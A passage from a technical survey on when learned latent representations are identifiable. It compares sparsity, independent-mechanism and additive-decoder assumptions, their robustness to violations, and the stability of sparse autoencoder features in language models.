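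| Model | x₁ | x₂ | Non-zero weights | IMA contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First triangular | s₁ + s₂ | s₂ | 3 | 0.35 |
| Second triangular | 1.41z₁ | 0.71z₁ + 0.71z₂ | 3 | 0.11 |
| Principal axes | 1.38u₁ − 0.32u₂ | 0.85u₁ + 0.53u₂ | 4 | 0 |
| Action-based | 0.45v₁ + 1.34v₂ | −0.45v₁ + 0.89v₂ | 4 | 0.02 |

The principal axes, the directions in which the data vary most and least, are always perpendicular. If a linear model has independent latents and orthogonal columns, its columns must point along these axes, so IMA selects the third model. Its latents are u₁ = 0.53s₁ + 0.85s₂ and u₂ = −0.85s₁ + 0.53s₂. If the data came from the shear, IMA would therefore return two mixtures of s₁ and s₂.

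Choosing the model with the fewest non-zero weights rules out the principal axes and leaves the two triangular models. Both have three non-zero weights, the fewest that can produce the right covariances, so they tie even though z₁ is an equal mixture of s₁ and s₂.

We need more than a covariance matrix to use mechanism sparsity. Suppose we can also take an action that raises x₁ and lowers x₂ by the same average amount, without changing their variances or covariance. In the fourth model, this action affects only v₁, whose two weights are equal and opposite. In the other three models it affects both latents, so minimising the number of links from the action selects the fourth model. If the action raised both observations equally, it would affect only s₂ in the first model, and the same criterion would select that model.

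This doesn't contradict the identifiability theorems, because their assumptions don't hold here. Every observation that depends on s₁ also depends on s₂, so structural sparsity fails, and the IMA theorem for independent latents allows at most one Gaussian latent. But the conflict also arises where a theorem does apply. Abrahamsen and Rigollet's algorithm provably recovers a typical sparse mixing matrix from Gaussian data. Minimising the IMA contrast on the same data would instead return the principal axes, which usually have no zero weights.

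If the mixing is linear and at most one latent is Gaussian, the data alone determine the rotation, so the penalties are not needed to choose it. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (2026) contrasts this solution with sparsity in linear factor models. If the mixing may be nonlinear, the penalties are again needed to choose between models, because the rotated-Gaussian transformation produces alternatives that fit the data equally well, whatever the latents' distributions are.

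Training a model several times would not reveal the problem, because with a strong IMA penalty every successful run on this example would find the principal axes, up to order and sign, even if the data came from the shear. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes consistency across training runs from agreement with the true latents.

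### Changing how we record the data

To see what each assumption depends on, we can re-encode the observations without losing information and check whether the assumption still holds.

Doubling a sensor's readings doubles one row of the Jacobian and leaves the zeros where they are, so structural sparsity still holds. Combining observations can break it. A Fourier transform replaces the pixels of an image with coefficients for wave patterns that cover the whole image. For an image with only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, the coefficients are their sum and difference, each divided by √2. If x₁ = s₁ and x₂ = s₂, each pixel depends on one latent but each coefficient depends on both, so structural sparsity fails. The transform can also create structural sparsity. If the latents are the strengths of the two wave patterns, both affect every pixel, but each affects only one coefficient.

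The sum of the absolute weights, the common substitute for counting links, does depend on units. For the two triangular models above, the sums are 3.0 and 2.8, which favours the second. If we double x₂, the sums become 4.0 and 4.2, which favours the first.

IMA depends on the inner products of the Jacobian's columns, which are the entries of JᵀJ. Multiplying the observations by an orthogonal matrix Q changes J to QJ but leaves these inner products unchanged, because (QJ)ᵀQJ = JᵀJ. Gresele and colleagues list this invariance among the properties of the IMA contrast. A suitably scaled Fourier transform is orthogonal, so pixels and Fourier coefficients give the same contrast.

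Rescaling one sensor changes the inner products, so a change of units can move the latents that IMA selects almost all the way from one triangular model to the other. In the two-variable example, if we multiply x₂ by 10, the selected latents are within one degree of rotation of s₁ and s₂. If we divide x₂ by 10 instead, they are within one degree of z₁ and z₂.

Mechanism sparsity requires only that the mixing function be smooth and invertible. If we re-encode the observations x = f(s) with a smooth, invertible function g whose inverse is also smooth, the mixing function changes from f to g∘f, but the latents and their graphs stay the same. Observation noise complicates this slightly, because the theory assumes additive Gaussian noise, which generally keeps that form only if g is linear plus a constant. For any other known g, we would have to undo the re-encoding before applying the theory.

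However, mechanism sparsity depends on how we record actions and time. Suppose a robot has two wheels with a separate command for each. Each command affects both the robot's speed and its rate of turning, but the sum of the commands affects only the speed, and their difference affects only the rate of turning. Recording the sum and difference therefore gives a sparser action graph than recording the two commands. Likewise, if one latent affects a second, which affects a third, halving the frame rate adds a link from the first to the third.

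| Assumption | Fourier coefficients instead of pixels | Rescaling one sensor | Any smooth invertible re-encoding | What we must observe | What may stay mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural sparsity | can fail | survives | can fail | samples in suitable coordinates | a latent and another that affects all the same observations |
| IMA | survives | can fail | can fail | samples with a suitable distance | potentially any latents, unless further conditions hold |
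| Mechanism sparsity | survives | survives | survives, apart from noise | sequences or actions | latents that share links |

The last column leaves out relabelling and rescaling, which are always possible. Structural assumptions can also allow partial recovery. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) defines a form of partial recovery that, for any two groups of observations, separates the latents that affect both from those that affect only one.

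### When are coordinates or distances privileged?

Structural sparsity makes sense only if the individual observed coordinates are meaningful, and IMA makes sense only if the distances between observations are meaningful. Simon and colleagues suggest that orthogonality and the possibility of every combination of values together define a factor. If so, changing one sensor's units could change the factors, unless there is a reason to prefer one way of measuring distance.

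Structural sparsity suits genes well. Each gene is a separate physical thing, and replacing the activity of two genes with their sum and difference would obscure which one a regulator affects. Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that interactions in gene-regulatory and metabolic networks are often sparse. But there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two cells' gene activity. Biologists often take logarithms of the activity values or rescale them for each gene, and either step can change the angles between the Jacobian's columns.

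Sensors also provide natural coordinates, but whether the links are sparse depends on where the sensors are. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a film crew in a safari park, where each microphone records almost every animal if all the microphones are close together. They also point out that a simple mechanism need not be sparse. Parallel rays of sunlight affect shadows in nearly the same simple way, but each shadow depends on a great many rays.

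A thermometer and a pressure gauge have no common unit, so a distance that combines their readings is arbitrary. Identical sensors share a unit, but IMA still depends on how many there are in each place. In the earlier example with x₁ = s₁ + s₂ and x₂ = s₁ − s₂, putting three more microphones beside the second raises the contrast as much as doubling the second's volume. The extra microphones don't affect structural sparsity, because they only repeat an existing row of zeros and non-zeros.

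Pixels all measure brightness, so we can define a distance between images without combining different units. However, image files usually store a nonlinear function of the light's intensity, and converting it back changes the angles between columns. Text also has natural coordinates, but they depend on whether we count words or letters. A topic may affect the frequency of only a few hundred words, but it affects the frequency of almost every letter. Distances between word counts are harder to justify than distances between images, because a few very common words dominate them.

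### Latents that interact only within groups

The assumptions agree when no observation depends on more than one latent. No two columns of the Jacobian are then non-zero in the same row, so the columns are orthogonal as well as sparse. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) extends this idea to groups of latents, such as all those that describe one object. It requires different groups to affect different pixels at any given moment, but a pixel can belong to different objects in different images. This suits moving objects much better than a fixed pattern of links between latents and pixels does.

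Matthes and colleagues also give weaker criteria, including one that allows overlaps such as shadows and reflections. They present a family of criteria because they think there is no universal notion of independent mechanisms comparable to statistical independence. Their theorems don't require the latents to be statistically independent, but the criterion for overlapping groups still needs an assumption that rules out cancellation, like the one in the 2022 theorem about sparse links.

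Another approach restricts how groups combine. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* (Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the observation is a sum with one term for each group. For example, an image of two balls on a black background is the sum of an image of each ball, if neither ball hides the other.

The argument is simplest with two latents, each forming its own group, so that x = f₁(s₁) + f₂(s₂). Suppose another additive decoder with latents ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ fits the same data. Since it is also a sum, its mixed second derivative with respect to ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ is zero. Using the chain rule to write this derivative in terms of the true decoder gives

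f₁′ ∂₁∂₂s₁ + f₂′ ∂₁∂₂s₂ + f₁″ (∂₁s₁)(∂₂s₁) + f₂″ (∂₁s₂)(∂₂s₂) = 0,

where ∂₁ and ∂₂ are derivatives with respect to ŝ₁ and ŝ₂. The terms f₁′, f₂′, f₁″ and f₂″ are vectors with one entry per pixel. If they are linearly independent, all four coefficients must be zero. In particular, (∂₁s₁)(∂₂s₁) = 0, so at each point s₁ responds to only one learned latent, and the same holds for s₂. To stop the matching from changing between regions, the theorem also requires the latents' range to be connected and each group's decoder to be one-to-one.

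For larger groups, the theorem recovers each group up to an invertible transformation, so a ball's learned coordinates may use different axes from the true ones. The latents can be strongly dependent, and some combinations of their values may never occur. But the decoder must be sufficiently nonlinear, because with linear mixing f₁″ and f₂″ are zero and the argument fails. All four models in the two-variable example are additive, so assuming additivity doesn't rule any of them out.

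Any invertible linear re-encoding, such as a Fourier transform or the rescaling of one sensor, preserves additivity, because applying a linear function to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each term and then adding. A nonlinear change of the brightness scale generally doesn't preserve additivity, but Lachapelle and colleagues point out that we can undo such a change if we know what it is. For example, if the groups' contributions multiply, taking logarithms makes them additive.

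They tested the theory on images of two balls, using ten random seeds for each decoder. In one data set the balls moved only vertically and were never both in the upper half of the image. The average rank correlation after matching, which measures recovery, was 91.5 per cent with an additive decoder and 70.6 per cent with a non-additive one. The additive decoder could also generate images with both balls in the upper half. When the balls moved in two dimensions with independent positions, the additive decoder scored 92.2 and the non-additive one 53.9. These scores measure how well each ball's position can be predicted from one learned group of latent variables. The researchers removed every image in which one ball hid the other, because an additive decoder can't represent such images.

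*Interaction Asymmetry* (Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2024) relaxes additivity. It assumes that parts of one concept interact in more complex ways than parts of different concepts. For example, a car can move without changing the street, but its front and back halves must move together for it to remain a car.

The complexity of an interaction is measured by the order of the derivatives involved. With no interaction, two groups never affect the same pixel at the same time. With first-order interaction, they can affect the same pixel, but their mixed second derivatives are zero, so the decoder is additive. With second-order interaction, one group can change how a pixel responds to another, but mixed third derivatives are zero, so the sum can also include products such as s₁s₂. The theorem covers all three cases and requires that no group can be split into two parts whose interaction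 is as simple as the interaction between groups, whatever coordinates we use within the group. It also requires a linear-independence condition similar to the one for additive decoders.

Computing high-order derivatives for images would be too expensive, so Brady and colleagues used a Transformer as the decoder and penalised each pixel for drawing on several groups. They combined this penalty with the usual objective of a variational autoencoder. One of their scores is higher when each pixel depends on fewer groups:

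| Training objective | Sprites | CLEVR6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 57.0 | 54.8 |
| With the interaction penalty | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| With the variational term | 92.8 | 80.3 |
| With both | 95.0 | 83.8 |

Sprites contains simple objects on a black background, and CLEVR6 contains rendered scenes with reflections. Most of the improvement came from the variational term. Brady and colleagues included this term to discourage the model from using more latents than it needs, but the term can also favour orthogonal columns. The experiment therefore doesn't show that limiting interactions separated the objects.

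In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the usefulness of a structural constraint depended strongly on the training task they paired it with. They trained models on the CausalVerse benchmark by reconstruction, contrastive learning and predicting masked parts of the input.

### Piecewise-affine decoders and mixtures

*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (2025) lists additive decoders among several direct restrictions on the mixing function, along with piecewise-affine ones. A piecewise-affine decoder divides the space of latents into regions and applies a different linear function plus a constant in each. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation have this form. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, combines such decoders with latents that follow a mixture of Gaussians, and needs neither labels for the mixture's components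 nor sparse links. The theorem has three main conditions:

1. No two combinations of a decoder rule and a mixture component produce the same Gaussian in the space of observations.
2. For each rule, there is a boundary in the space of observations where that rule alone starts or stops contributing to the data.
3. The only linear function plus a constant that leaves the mixture unchanged is the identity.

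The third condition fails for a single standard Gaussian. Rotation leaves this distribution unchanged, so all four models in the two-variable example can fit the same data. A typical mixture of two or more Gaussians doesn't have this symmetry.

The proof compares two models that fit the same data. Away from the boundaries, the density of the observations is a sum of Gaussian densities. Different Gaussian densities are linearly independent, so the terms of the two models must match one to one. At a boundary where one rule of the true model stops contributing, exactly one rule of the learned model must stop too. In each model, the terms that disappear are all the mixture components transformed by that rule. Applying the learned rule and then the inverse of the true one therefore maps the learned components onto the true ones. Each pair of rules gives such a map. If two of these maps differed,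 composing one with the inverse of the other would give a nontrivial symmetry of the mixture, which the third condition rules out, so all the maps must be the same.

This determines the decoder and the latents' distribution up to a single linear map plus a constant, which can still mix the latents. If the latents are independent within each component and the components' variances differ suitably, the map can only reorder, rescale and shift the latents. The theorem allows discontinuous decoders and decoders that send several latent values to the same observation, although in the latter case an observation doesn't determine a single latent value. The conditions still hold after any invertible linear re-encoding of the observations, such as rescaling one sensor, but generally not after a nonlinear one.

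A nearly symmetric mixture requires far more data. In a one-dimensional family of examples, Wu found that the sample size needed to distinguish the true decoder from a rival rose from 29 to 29,211 as the distance from symmetry fell from 0.64 to 0.02. The theorem also requires equal numbers of latents and observations, which excludes ordinary photographs. Wu doesn't provide a method for estimating the model from data.

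## How do the methods fare when the assumptions hold only roughly?

The identifiability theorems describe an ideal case in which the assumptions hold exactly, the sample is infinite, and training finds the best possible model. Real applications can differ from this in three ways. The assumption may be false, for example if the Jacobian's columns are 85 degrees apart instead of 90. The sample may be too small to estimate the distribution of the observations accurately. Or the optimiser may stop at a model with more links, or a higher IMA contrast, than the best one. It matters which of these went wrong, because neither more data nor longer training can fix a false assumption.

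### Small violations and large errors

Suppose two independent standard Gaussian latents mix linearly into two observations, and the columns of the mixing matrix are perpendicular, with lengths 1 and 0.95. Because the lengths differ, the data have a unique pair of principal axes, and minimising the IMA contrast recovers the latents exactly. If one column is tilted by 5 degrees, the true model's contrast rises from 0 to only 0.004, but the latents IMA selects are rotated by 30 degrees from the true ones. With column lengths of 1 and 0.5, the same tilt rotates the selected latents by only 3 degrees.

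When the columns have nearly equal lengths, the data form a nearly round cloud, and a slight change in the cloud can rotate its principal axes by a large angle. A small sample also makes the estimated axes less accurate. With perpendicular columns and 1,000 samples, the estimated axes are typically off by roughly 15 degrees for a nearly round cloud and about 1 degree for an elongated one.

An exact theorem applies equally to both cases, since perpendicular columns give perfect recovery in each, but it doesn't cover columns at 85 degrees. That requires a stability result, which bounds the error in the learned latents in terms of the size of the violation. A stability result needs a measure of the violation and a proof that the error goes to zero as the violation does. To be useful for a particular data set, it also needs the constant that relates the two, which in this example depends on how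 different the column lengths are.

### Mixing functions that are only roughly orthogonal

The first tests of IMA used mixing functions that satisfied it exactly. *Probing the Robustness of Independent Mechanism Analysis for Representation Learning* (Sliwa, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) instead used random neural networks with five latents, five observations and 2 to 20 layers. Each layer multiplied its input by a random orthogonal matrix, then applied a nonlinear function to each coordinate. The orthogonal matrix keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular, but the nonlinear function stretches some coordinates more than others, so the contrast of the true model rose steadily with the number of layers.

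They compared these networks with Darmois solutions for the same data, learned with triangular normalising flows. Up to about 10 to 12 layers, the Darmois solutions had the higher contrast, so the contrast could still be used to distinguish them from the true solution. The comparison is less reliable for deeper networks, because the flows fitted their data less well.

They then trained flows without the triangular restriction, using 20 mixing functions for each depth. With few layers, most of the models trained with the IMA penalty had an MCC close to 1, while results without it varied widely. Recovery worsened as the number of layers grew. Beyond about ten layers the two sets of results overlapped, although the average was still higher with the penalty. Standard penalties on the size of the flow's weights did not improve the MCC on four-layer networks, which suggests that the benefit was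 specific to orthogonality.

Without the IMA penalty, the learned model's contrast rose during training. With two latents, the log-likelihood of an observation is the log density of its learned latents minus the log of the area of the parallelogram spanned by the Jacobian's two columns. Training can raise the likelihood by making the columns more nearly parallel, which shrinks this area. When the penalty has weight 1, the product of the columns' lengths replaces the area in the objective, so making the columns more nearly parallel no longer helps.

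However, this was a mild test because the matrices were orthogonal. In an appendix, Sliwa and colleagues instead drew the weights from a uniform distribution, as earlier work on nonlinear ICA had done. The Darmois solutions then had a lower contrast than the true networks at every depth tested, from two to five layers. Minimising the contrast would therefore lead to a spurious solution rather than the true one. IMA can tolerate some departure from orthogonality, but how much depends on the kind of mixing function, which nobody knows in advance for a real data set.

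### Noise that depends on the latents

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) derive an error bound for a different assumption in *Towards Identifiable Representations Under Misspecified Structure*. Several identifiability results divide the observations into three blocks and assume that the blocks are independent of one another given the latents. Chest X-rays can violate this assumption if the latent is the state of a patient's lung cancer. How deeply the patient breathes in may depend on the disease, and it changes many regions of the image at once, so these regions remain dependent even among patients whose cancer is in the same state.

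The proof builds a linear operator from the joint distribution of the blocks. If the blocks are conditionally independent, different values of the latents correspond to different spectral values of this operator (the equivalent of a matrix's eigenvalues). A violation of conditional independence shifts the spectral values. The first theorem covers violations too small to make two of them coincide, so the size of the violation matters relative to a gap, as with the column lengths above. Under some further conditions, the learned latents are then an invertible function of the true ones, though this function may still mix them. If the latents are also independent and satisfy structural sparsity, and the learned model has no more links than the true one, the latents are recovered up to relabelling and rescaling.

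For larger violations, a second theorem bounds the distance between the learned latents and the nearest invertible function of the true ones. The bound is proportional to the size of the violation, but it applies only to the latents as a whole, so a model could have zero error by this measure and still mix all the true latents together. Li and colleagues leave a bound for individual latents to future work. The size of the violation also depends on how the observations behave given the true latents, so nobody can measure it from the observations alone.

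In simulations with three latents, nine observations and ten random seeds, their method reached an average MCC of 0.87. With 8, 12 and 18 latents the figures were 0.80, 0.68 and 0.61, compared with 0.64, 0.51 and 0.47 for a model that assumes conditional independence. Making the sparsity penalty ten times stronger lowered the MCC from 0.87 to 0.68.

The data with three latents easily satisfied structural sparsity, since six of the nine observations each depended on only one latent. These experiments therefore tested a violation of conditional independence but not of sparsity. The closest evidence on violating sparsity comes from the clique-search simulations described earlier, in which recovery declined gradually as more latents lost their anchor features.

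### When the ambiguity is tiny

A model that is not identifiable can still come very close. *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions* (Cui and Xu, 2026) studies yes-or-no responses, such as right and wrong answers in an exam. The probability that someone answers question j correctly is f(βⱼ + αⱼ·z), where z lists the person's latent abilities, βⱼ reflects how easy the question is, and αⱼ describes how strongly it draws on each ability. The paper assumes that the function f, such as the logistic function, and the number of abilities are known, and that answers are independent given the abilities. The distribution of abilities in the population can have almost any shape.

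Cui and Xu prove that the answers almost never determine the parameters exactly. If one question becomes very slightly easier, a slightly different distribution of abilities can keep the probability of every pattern of answers the same. This is possible because p questions have only 2ᵖ patterns of answers, which impose a finite number of constraints on a distribution with infinitely many degrees of freedom. The result holds even if we fix the distribution's mean, variance and any finite number of higher moments.

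However, all the parameters that fit the same data lie close together. They differ by at most C exp(−c(log p)²) for some constants C and c, and this bound shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. Roughly speaking, the answers to many questions determine each person's abilities quite precisely, so changing the distribution can do little to compensate for wrong parameters. In a simulation with one ability and six questions, a different distribution could compensate for a common rescaling of the αⱼ by at most about one part in 10³⁴. The ambiguity was larger with three abilities, but it also shrank quickly as the number of questions grew. The bound on the ambiguity in the distribution of abilities shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√p.

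The bound requires bounded parameters, questions that between them draw on every combination of abilities, and few people with extreme abilities. It leaves the rotation of the abilities undetermined, but sparse links can help determine it. Suppose every question depends on one general ability and at most one specialised ability, we know which one, and the general ability is uncorrelated with the specialised ones. Cui and Xu show that, under some regularity conditions, the abilities are then determined up to their signs and an equally small error.

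This finding applies to models in which the nonlinear function f is known and acts on a weighted sum of the latents, so only the weights and the distribution are unknown. It doesn't extend to nonlinear ICA with an unrestricted decoder, where the rotated-Gaussian transformation produces spurious solutions however many observations there are.

### Agreement between training runs

Nelson and colleagues define both consistency across training runs and recovery of the true latents with an error tolerance ε. Representations are consistent if those from any two optimal runs differ by at most ε after a simple transformation, such as a rotation. Recovery requires the representations from any optimal run to match the true latents to within ε after such a transformation. Consistency is easier to check because nobody can observe the true latents.

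The consistency of autoencoders provably depends on how much the decoder distorts distances. Suppose two decoders can produce the same outputs, and each changes the distances between nearby points only slightly. Mapping one model's latents to the outputs and then back to the other model's latents also changes distances only slightly, so this map is close to a rotation, perhaps with a reflection and a shift. The error in this approximation is at most a constant times √(2L + L²), where 1 + L is the largest factor by which the decoder locally stretches or shrinks distances. Reducing L a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001, reduces the square root only tenfold, from 0.14 to 0.014.

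This result assumes almost nothing about the process that generated the data. To show that the learned latents are close to the true ones, Nelson and colleagues assume that the true mixing function also nearly preserves distances, that the latents are independent and non-Gaussian, and that the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly. Linear ICA can then remove the rotation. If a mixing function preserves distances exactly, its Jacobian has perpendicular columns of length one, so this assumption about the mixing function is stronger than IMA's.

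They also compared pairs of networks with the same architecture and data but separate training runs. The networks' representations matched much more closely as whole spaces than latent by latent. For two Pythia-160M language models, the average difference was 0.219 of the representation's diameter after the best relabelling, but 0.150 after the best rotation. Applying ICA to each model's representation reduced the difference from 0.219 to 0.202, a quarter of the reduction from the best rotation. For two ResNet-18 image classifiers, ICA achieved 40 per cent of the rotation's reduction.

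One test measured recovery on four image benchmarks with known factors, using a modularity score that is highest when each learned latent carries information about only one factor. Applying ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for a β-VAE. But on the one benchmark with photographs of a real robot, the score rose only from 0.42 to 0.44. The researchers used the true factors to choose the training settings, so these are best-case results.

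### Sparse activity and dictionary learning

Researchers who study trained neural networks usually rely on sparse activity rather than sparse links. A language model may represent many thousands of concepts, but few of them are relevant to any one sentence. A latent for legal citations would be zero for almost every input, but when active it could affect every neuron in a layer, so the Jacobian can be completely dense.

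The basic model is x = Az, where z has more entries than x but at most k of them are non-zero. The columns of A form a dictionary, and dictionary learning estimates both A and z from samples of x. If we know A, the sparse code z is unique whenever the spark of A, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, exceeds 2k. This is because if two different codes with at most k non-zero entries gave the same x, their difference would have at most 2k non-zero entries and A would map it to zero, so 2k or fewer columns would be linearly dependent.

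For example, the dictionary with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) has spark 3, because any two columns are linearly independent but all three are not. Every code with one active latent is unique, but the condition fails with two, since the point (2, 1) could be twice the first column plus the second, or the first column plus the third.

When A is unknown, sparse activity can still reveal it. If only one latent is active at a time, the data lie on lines that point along the columns of A. If two are active, the data lie on planes, and each column points along a line where several planes intersect. Recovering A this way requires samples with enough different combinations of active latents. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) proves that dictionary learning typically has a unique solution, and that the solution is stable when the observations are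 noisy. The Gaussian example lacked this kind of guarantee, but the guarantee still assumes that the underlying signals are sparse.

### Can sparse coding recover what a network represents?

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, explain why a classifier's activity might take the form Az. Suppose an invertible, possibly nonlinear function generates an image from sparse latents z, and the probability of each label depends, through a softmax, on fewer weighted sums than there are latents, A\*z. If a classifier has enough neurons and reaches the global minimum of its training loss, the part of its activity that affects the output is a linear function of the latents, Az. Zhou and Klindt prove that A loses the same information as A\*. If the spark of A\* exceeds 2k, so does the spark of A, and the activity determines every latent.

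Anyone who knew the dictionary A could therefore compute z from the activity. In practice, researchers see only the activity and have to learn A as well, which this theorem doesn't cover. Zhou and Klindt tested both cases with 16 latents that the network compressed into eight dimensions. Given A, sparse regression recovered the latents almost perfectly with one, two or three active at a time. Without A, dictionary learning reached an MCC of about 0.86 with one active latent and did notably worse with more.

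The result for one active latent is surprisingly low. The activity had no noise, so each sample lay on one of 16 rays, and a few thousand samples should be enough to find all of them. The shortfall probably comes from the learning algorithm rather than the data or the assumptions.

Another of their theorems gives conditions under which each neuron responds to a single latent. They include non-negative latents, non-negative activity and a preference for low activity. Even on data that satisfied these conditions, only three of ten training runs reached an MCC of 0.90 within a million updates. With a suitable amount of weight decay, which penalises large weights, all ten did. Zhou and Klindt then kept this setting and violated the conditions on the data one at a time, with ten seeds for each:

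| Latents, given the label | Average MCC |
|---|---|
| As the theorem assumes (independent, exponential) | 0.99 |
| Gamma distribution instead of exponential | 0.99 |
| Correlation of 0.5 between latents | 0.97 |
| Log-normal distribution | 0.67 |
| Less predictable for some labels than for others | 0.66 |
| The same, but with a bias term for each label | 0.96 |
| Signs flipped with probability 0.1 | 0.77 |
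| Signs flipped with probability 0.5 | 0.05 |

Some violations barely affected recovery and others ruined it, and the theorem cannot be used to predict which ones would do so. When the latents were less predictable for some labels, a linear function of the network's activity still explained 96 per cent of their variance, so the network had kept the latents but mixed them together.

### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features twice?

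A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that performs a kind of dictionary learning. Researchers run text through a language model, record the activity h of one layer, and train the SAE to reconstruct h. Its encoder computes z = σ(Wh + b), where σ sets most entries to zero, and its decoder sums dictionary columns weighted by z. Some SAEs penalise the sum of the activations, while TopK SAEs keep only the k largest. Researchers treat each latent and its column as a feature of the language model, and interpret it by looking at the text that activates it.

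*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares two TopK SAEs, each with about 32,000 latents, on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both were trained on the same data in the same order, so only their random starting weights differed. Paulo and Belrose matched the features one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared. With nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of the features in each appeared in none of the others. In a larger test on Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared 30 per cent of their features.

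Many of the unshared features had convincing interpretations. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. Another run may therefore not find a feature even if it is interpretable. Overlap fell with more latents or more of them active at once, and rose with longer training. SAEs that penalised the sum of the activations overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

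Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to a loss function with many local optima. That would be a failure of optimisation, but the objective itself may also fail to single out the true features. Suppose the latents for "red" and "square" are often active together in fixed proportions. An SAE with a spare latent can use it for "red square" and describe these cases with one active latent instead of two, which makes its description sparser than the true one.

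*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) found that some features in larger SAEs are combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary columns of the first, and the columns often decomposed into features that a smaller SAE had found. In a separate test, they stitched SAEs together to compare them and concluded that individual SAEs also miss features. If features can be both missing and composite, dictionary size partly determines which features researchers find. They suggest choosing the size to suit the task or looking for other ways to find basic units.

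More recently, in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with about 16,000 latents. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75 per cent of the others. This figure isn't directly comparable with the one for Pythia, because the model differs, the dictionary is smaller and the matching uses only decoder directions.

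The unstable features were active less often than the stable ones, and more of them responded to fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on the reconstruction or on the language model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. But the unstable features together spanned nearly the same subspace in every run, so they were not just noise, although each run divided that subspace into different features. In simulations with known features, SAEs also recovered a low-dimensional subspace but not the individual features in it. This resembles the rotation ambiguity of Gaussian latents.

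The share of features that are stable also depends heavily on settings such as the number of active latents. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that after one billion training tokens, about 64 per cent of features were stable with 64 active latents, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. More training made features more stable with 64 or 128 active latents but made little difference with 256. Six statistics from a single run predicted which features would be stable with an AUROC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Researchers may therefore be able to flag features that are likely to be unstable without training many SAEs.

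The percentages also depend on which latents researchers count and how they define a match. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) excludes latents whose encoder and decoder directions barely align, which it treats as collapsed, and gives separate figures for a loose and a strict definition.

### Testing without the true latents

If two runs return different features, at least one of them has missed a true feature or found a false one. Comparing the runs' losses on held-out data can help explain why. If one loss is clearly lower, the optimiser probably failed in the run with the higher loss. If the losses are equal, several solutions may minimise the objective equally well. If the runs agree better when the sample is larger, the sample was probably too small. For SAEs, longer training usually means more data, so experiments need to vary the two separately.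 Agreement between runs is weaker evidence of success than disagreement is of failure, because every run can make the same mistake, as IMA does with data from the shear.

Researchers can also generate artificial data from a model they have already fitted, so that they know the true latents, and apply the same method to that data. If the method can't recover these latents from a sample of the original size, they have little reason to trust its results on the real data. Success would show only that the method works when its assumptions are true.

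Random controls test whether an apparently good result is meaningful. Heap and colleagues (2025), cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that SAEs can yield plausible automatic interpretations even when the language model's weights are random. Plausible interpretations therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines more generally whether SAEs do better than random baselines.

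Nelson and colleagues compared ICA with a random rotation, using a pretrained autoencoder's representations of microscope images of cells. They trained a classifier on these representations to detect whether a particular gene had been disrupted. The classifier used decision trees, which split on one latent at a time, so the choice of axes mattered. They tested it on cells from plates it had not seen, where differences in laboratory conditions could mislead it. For the gene MTOR, the average AUROC was 0.690 after whitening the representation, 0.705 after also applying ICA, and 0.679 after applying a random rotation instead of ICA. ICA's axes were more useful than random ones, but the gain was small, and axes can be useful without being the true latents.

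Comparing different networks is a harder test than retraining one network with a new seed. Zhou and Klindt reasoned that if two networks have both recovered true latents, interpretable neurons in one should have close counterparts in the other. This held for all 12 comparisons among four image models and more weakly for language models. In recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques, the correlations were only 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant. Even a strong correlation among the image models could reflect shared biases, since all four learned from similar photographs.

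## Are human concepts sparsely and independently related to the world?

The tests so far compare learned latents with known ones or with one another. Many researchers also want latents to match human concepts, and the assumptions help with this only if human concepts satisfy them. If human concepts interact sparsely, people should explain most events by a few causes. If each concept changes the observations in its own direction, people should be able to attend to one concept and ignore the others. If the links from concepts to observations are sparse, some observable sign should depend on one but not the other of any two concepts.

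Experiments on people can reveal how they organise the world, but they give at most indirect evidence of its actual structure. For example, someone may expect an event to have few causes because most events do, or because they can't keep track of many.

### Bengio's sparse graph of concepts

Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, proposed that a conscious thought combines only a few concepts. In his model, a network summarises what an agent has perceived as a very long vector, and an attention mechanism picks out a handful of elements that together should make a useful statement about the world. For example, an agent can easily predict whether a falling pile of blocks will fall off the table, even though it is very hard to predict where each block will land. A thought of this kind translates easily into a sentence, so Bengio suggested that language could help a learner find elements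 that match single words or phrases. He proposed simple experiments to test the idea but did not report any.

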